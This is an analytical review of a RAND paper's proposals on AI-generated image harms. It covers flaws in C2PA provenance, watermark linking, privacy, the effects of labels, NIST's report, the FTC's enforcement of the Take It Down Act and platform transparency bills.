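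Locker, Heitzenrater and Helmus are more pessimistic in *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a 2025 RAND commentary. Helmus had reviewed Chandra's paper. They argue that C2PA depends on every step from camera to screen following the standard, which is unrealistic on an open internet where most platforms recompress uploads. The Indicator results support their view of current practice, but LinkedIn's perfect score on images from two companies suggests that a determined platform can do much better.

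### Security flaws in the standard

Chandra mostly assumes that signed records will be sound if companies adopt them. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found flaws in how the standard uses cryptography and in the checks it lets validators skip, but none in the underlying cryptography.

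Their clearest example involves a Nikon Z6 III camera that Adam Horshack had tricked into signing an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have warned everyone not to trust its signatures. Months later, one of Adobe's validators still reported the image's signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns.

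The researchers also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, and a validator displayed the false location. The phone had put the location in a part of the file that the hash did not cover, so that people could remove the location later. Whoever reposted the flood photograph could use this method to make its record match the wrong city in the caption.

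Golaszewski and colleagues used formal methods, which check a system's rules mathematically, to show that an attacker could also replace a record's signing time. Records can stop working even without an attack. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

Most of these faults look fixable. The researchers say that the January 2026 version of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that the April version addressed none of their concerns. For an ordinary social media user, missing records are a much bigger problem than forged ones, because removing a record takes far less skill. Courts and newsrooms have more reason to worry about forgery, because they might treat a valid signature as proof.

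### Linking records to watermarks

A watermark can address these problems by serving as a backup for the record. The watermark carries an identifying number, and the signer stores a copy of the signed record online. If a platform strips the metadata, software can read the number from the pixels and retrieve the record. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian partners recommend this arrangement, with perceptual hashing as another way to find the record. Young and colleagues also favour linking signed records to watermarks, but consider hashing too unreliable for anything beyond manual investigation. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it is not a neutral judge of the standard, though it openly discusses the weaknesses in its report.

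Companies have started to combine the methods. Williams (2026) reports in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* that the French company Mistral now uses both where file formats allow. Marking is on by default in its Vibe app but off by default for developers who build their own products on its models. Rijsbosch and colleagues had already identified such developers as a weak point, because marks in a company's own app often did not carry over to other apps using its models.

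A linked watermark could recover the record of origin for the fake bridge collapse if the platform checked for the watermark. It would not help with the intimate fake, which came from an open model that adds no watermark, or with the caption on the flood photograph.

Combined methods are also vulnerable to what Young and colleagues call reversal attacks, which make real images look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. For instance, someone could make a small AI edit to an embarrassing genuine photograph so that its record truthfully mentions AI and viewers dismiss the whole picture. The report recommends showing where in the image an edit occurred, which a simple "made with AI" label cannot do.

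News photographers now face an accidental version of this problem. In November 2026, *The New York Times* told its freelancers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments because its AI features might mark their photographs as AI-generated without them noticing. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), Adobe says that its programs add these labels automatically when someone uses certain generative tools, and that users cannot turn the labels off.

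### Privacy

Chandra wants provenance to be opt-in, and the C2PA standard lets creators leave out or redact sensitive details. But the World Privacy Forum warns that companies using the standard can override these protections in their own products.

Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a hypothetical case from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Later she wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the file's record of origin could identify her. The case shows that "opt-in" may not be a real choice for people whose work requires it.

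Chandra's proposal runs into problems whether provenance is voluntary or expected. Deceptive users can leave it out if it stays voluntary, but if platforms come to expect it, people with good reasons for anonymity may look suspicious. The NSA and its partners advise against distrusting an image just because it lacks credentials, but they expect that the public may do so anyway once credentials become common.

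### What labels do to viewers' beliefs

Even an accurate label helps only if viewers interpret it sensibly. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of a representative sample of British adults saw a text labelled as AI-generated and the other half saw it without a label. The label made people judge the content less accurate but had limited other effects. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and some found no significant effect on credibility. These findings are only indirect evidence about images, but they suggest that an AI label may lower belief in accurate content as well as false content.

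*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, attributed either to a person or to AI. The AI attribution reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

The same review describes an "implied truth effect" in research on credibility warnings. When only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. If AI labels have the same effect, the 90 synthetic images that Instagram left unlabelled in Indicator's test may have looked more believable than they would have on a platform with no labels.

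## The four policy proposals and their outcomes, 2024 to 2026

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop "robust provenance" and watermarking for their models' output. Chandra saw some advantages in a voluntary promise, since companies cooperate more readily, share more information and can improve a method as they learn. But nobody could hold a company to its promise, and each company could carry it out differently. Without common standards and some regulation of social media, she expected policy on image authenticity to be "a toothless endeavor".

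Chandra's worry about common standards still looks well founded. In the March 2026 test, LinkedIn missed the AI labels on Meta's images only because its software did not read Meta's format.

Three of Chandra's four proposals depend on each other. NIST would lead the development of standards, a working group would advise it, and Congress would then require platforms and large AI developers to follow the standards. The fourth proposal, for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could be carried out without the others, and later events match it most closely.

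### Standards from NIST

NIST helps develop standards by building agreement among experts and working with the organisations that issue them. Chandra thought NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework was too vague to help with harmful images, and she wanted standards that an engineer could follow. One might require, for example, that a robust watermark reveal tampering and be hard to crop out or remove. Another might require provenance tools to be opt-in. Companies would first try out possible standards with NIST in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial, and NIST would use the results to judge which ones worked.

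Executive Order 14110 had already directed NIST to develop standards on digital authenticity and synthetic content for the government's own use. In her proposal, Chandra was therefore partly endorsing work that had begun. Her main addition was the final step, in which Congress would make the standards binding on companies.

NIST released a draft of Chandra and colleagues' report on synthetic content in April 2024, took comments until 2 June, and published the final version that November. The report is an overview of methods and sets no standard. The final version added a warning to the summary that the effectiveness of many of the methods has not been fully examined, and that most may be years away from wide use on mobile devices.

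In the report's chapter on testing, Chandra and colleagues explain that a watermark can be tested for how accurately software finds it in an unaltered image, how well it survives edits and attacks, and how much it spoils the picture. They do not say how well a watermark must perform on any of these tests. They also ask whether a detector is good enough if it catches 80 percent of synthetic content and wrongly flags 1 percent of real content, and answer that it depends on the use.

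NIST had good reason not to set a single pass mark for detectors, because the same error rates can be acceptable for one use and not for another. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones. If 20 of 1,000 images are AI-generated, it flags 16 of them and about 10 real ones. A fact-checker could use those results to choose which pictures to examine first, but a platform that deleted every flagged picture would remove a lot of real photographs. However, NIST's report listed possible measurements without setting a requirement that companies could meet or violate, so Congress could not simply write it into law.

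The NIST report is also more cautious about transparency than the RAND paper. It warns of "a false sense of trust" when an image passes every technical check but someone presents it out of context, as with the flood photograph and its false caption. It adds that researchers had studied the potential harms of metadata schemes but had not measured how well the schemes deliver their intended benefits.

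The biggest difference is NIST's chapter on preventing CSAM and NCII. The RAND paper treats the weakness of safeguards inside generators as a reason to concentrate on authenticity. The NIST chapter covers those safeguards (filtering training data, screening requests, checking finished images and testing models before release), as well as hashing and provenance. It finds a lack of evidence that provenance labels reduce the harm from such images. It also discusses the risk, not mentioned in the RAND paper, that an abuser could add an AI mark to a photograph of real abuse so that investigators are less likely to look for the child.

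Testing whether a model can produce CSAM is legally difficult, because producing it is generally illegal and US law gives companies no immunity for tests. Chandra and colleagues suggest that testers could instead check separately whether a model can make adult sexual images, whether it can make photorealistic images of children, and how well it combines other, harmless concepts. A model that does all three well may also be able to make sexual images of children, so testers could assess the risk without producing any. This turns the RAND paper's argument about beach and school pictures into a practical test. Unlike the RAND paper, the NIST report cites an experiment on how diffusion models combine concepts, but it says that researchers are still studying how reliable such a test is.

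President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, two months after NIST published the final report. The report had no legal force, but the revocation removed the presidential instruction on which Chandra had based her first proposal. By then NIST had surveyed the methods, but the binding standards she wanted did not yet exist.

### A working group

Chandra wanted the Department of Commerce and NIST to set up a formal working group of government, industry and civil society on harms from AI-generated images. She wrote that no such group existed. Companies would explain which authenticity methods they were exploring, and all three branches of government would draw on what the group learned.

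Chandra's first proposal mentions two bodies through which NIST was already working on generative AI, a public working group and an AI consortium. The consortium had its own group on synthetic content. The group she proposed would deal only with images, but its purpose was more ambitious, since it would help the government create and enforce rules. She does not say who would choose the members, whether the group would publish its findings, or what would happen if a company refused to share its plans.

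NIST consulted widely on its report, asking for evidence on how well safeguards against CSAM and NCII worked, including on open and closed models. But a public comment period mostly lets outsiders respond to a text officials have already drafted. It does not bring companies that make image generators together with social media platforms to agree on a file format.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Synthetic Content Report* (2024) lists seven common approaches, from watermarking to legal restrictions on impersonation. Coordination was harder than coming up with ideas. In November 2024, Chandra and colleagues still wanted industry, civil society and law enforcement to work out how to share hashes of AI-generated abuse images. They also wanted a shared database of models built to make such images, so that sites could remove them.

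A working group might have noticed the mismatch between Meta's labels and LinkedIn's software sooner. But I doubt it would have fixed the problem without some pressure on the companies, because many of them could already meet through C2PA.

### The FTC and the Take It Down Act

Chandra wanted the FTC to impose costs on businesses that profit from nonconsensual sexual images, and to investigate harmful open image generators. The agency had already authorised civil investigative demands about AI products in November 2023, for a period of ten years. These demands legally oblige companies to provide documents, information or testimony.

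This approach can work against a site that sells access to an altered model. It is much less useful against someone who downloads a model and makes a fake for free, because there is no business to fine and the FTC cannot recall downloaded copies.

Congress gave the FTC its clearest new power over intimate images in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images on request. The FTC began enforcing that requirement on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026).

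Suppose someone posts the fake intimate image from the previous section, made with an open model and carrying no record of origin. The woman it shows can send the platform a removal request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the request needs her signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of her good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. If it does not, she can complain to the FTC.

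She does not have to prove that AI made the image, so the missing record doesn't matter. Chandra said victims needed this kind of legal recourse in addition to authenticity measures. As the NIST report describes, people usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so the platform relies on her statement instead. But a platform with 48 hours to act may find it hard to recognise a false request.

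The process starts only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but Orrick counts this duty among the parts of the law that remain uncertain. A perceptual hash could find a cropped copy, but a platform might argue that it is not identical.

In the week before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. xAI, whose Grok tool had produced sexualised images of real people a few months earlier, did not answer CyberScoop's questions about its preparations.

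The FTC then sent warning letters about "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person. MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) dates the letters to 20 May, and JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that they went to 12 companies, which the agency did not publicly name. The FTC told the companies that they appeared to be breaking the law and could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If the agency counted every ignored request as a separate violation, a site that ignored 100 requests could owe more than $5 million.

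These are the businesses that Chandra had in mind, but the complaint against them is narrower than hers. In its letters, the FTC faults the companies for giving victims no way to request removal of images on their sites. A company could add a removal form and go on making the images. The removal duty applies to services that provide a forum for user content, so a company whose tool sends each picture privately to the customer might argue that it is not covered. The FTC also mentions its older powers against unfair or deceptive practices, which could support a broader case. It says the letters are not formal findings that the companies broke the law.

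The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act so far. In September, it was still explaining to victims how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency had then been enforcing the law for only about four months, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

Other authorities have gone further. The Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Minnesota banned nudification technology, which is closer to what Chandra wanted because it targets the tool. xAI sued to block that law in July 2026. In *nudify*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that Minnesota drafted its ban so broadly that it is clearly unconstitutional. A ban on tools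 is hard to draft narrowly because a general image editor with many lawful uses can also undress someone in a photograph. A removal law avoids that problem by dealing with one image at a time, but it applies only after the image has been published.

In September 2025 the FTC also settled a case that involved no AI tool, over claims that Aylo, an online content platform, had done little to block CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn argues in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) that the settlement will undermine criminal prosecutions. If Pfefferkorn is right, Chandra's proposal needs more care than the paper gives it, because a penalty meant to protect children could make it harder to convict their abusers.

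### Congress and the platforms

Under Chandra's last proposal, very large platforms would publish reports twice a year, platforms would have to show users where AI-generated images came from, and Congress would pass two bills on platform transparency.

Each platform would report how many harmful AI-generated images had spread, how many it had removed, how many users had engaged with confirmed AI disinformation, and where the harm originated. Large platforms already published their own reports, but no common rule governed their contents. Chandra modeled the proposal on the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which she credits with getting TikTok to open some of its data to European researchers.

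Such reports would have been useful during the Grok episode, when xAI could not reliably say how many abusive images it had removed from its separate app and website. But a platform can count only the images it finds. If its removals double, users may be posting twice as many harmful images, or its software may be catching more of them. The reports would also need to estimate how many images the platform missed, perhaps by checking a random sample of posts, but Chandra does not ask for this.

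For the second part, Chandra wanted Congress to require that users can see an image's provenance, especially if the image is political or sexual, but to leave the design to the companies. The law would rely on future NIST standards, so a delay at NIST would also delay the law. The design also matters more than she acknowledges. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy Provenance and Authentication Expert Insights and Questions* contrasts an AI-generated infographic that displays accurate data with a real photograph cropped to mislead. A label that says only "AI" or "not AI" would make viewers suspicious of the infographic rather than the photograph.

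California and the European Union have passed laws that focus mainly on the companies behind AI generators, whereas Chandra's proposal concentrates on what platforms show their users. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image generators to put hidden disclosures in their images and to offer a free tool for checking them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Viewers need both approaches, because a platform can only display a mark if an image has one, and the mark doesn't help viewers if the platform fails to show it, as Instagram mostly did in the March 2026 test.

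In the third part, Chandra mistakenly calls the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act "existing social media regulation". Both were bills that Congress had not passed.

The first bill would make large platforms give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. A platform that refused could face FTC enforcement and lose its protection under Section 230, the law that stops courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. This bill is the more useful of the two for the questions in Chandra's paper, because researchers still lack good measurements of how AI-generated images affect what people believe, partly because they depend on the data platforms choose to release.

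The second proposal would require large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and civic debate, and to undergo audits. Chandra writes that its mandate "is written to include generative AI harms". The wording may be broad enough to cover them, but the text she cites dates from February 2022, months before the open release of Stable Diffusion, so its drafters were probably not thinking much about image generators.

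Both bills were also in a weaker position than Chandra suggests. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, so the 2022 text had lapsed in January 2023, more than a year before her paper appeared. Senators reintroduced the researcher access bill in June 2023, and that version had until January 2025 to pass.

Chandra was right, however, that Congress could act without first reforming Section 230. It did so with the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms a specific duty to remove certain images. The act does not require the regular reports, provenance displays or researcher access that she wanted.

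### Reception

Chandra's paper seems to have attracted little published comment. Even the final NIST report that she co-wrote does not list it in the bibliography, though the report cites several of the same sources, including David Thiel's investigation of LAION-5B and Emanuel Maiberg's reporting on CivitAI. Some of the paper's arguments also appear in the report, such as the point that harmless descriptions can be used to get round blocked words.
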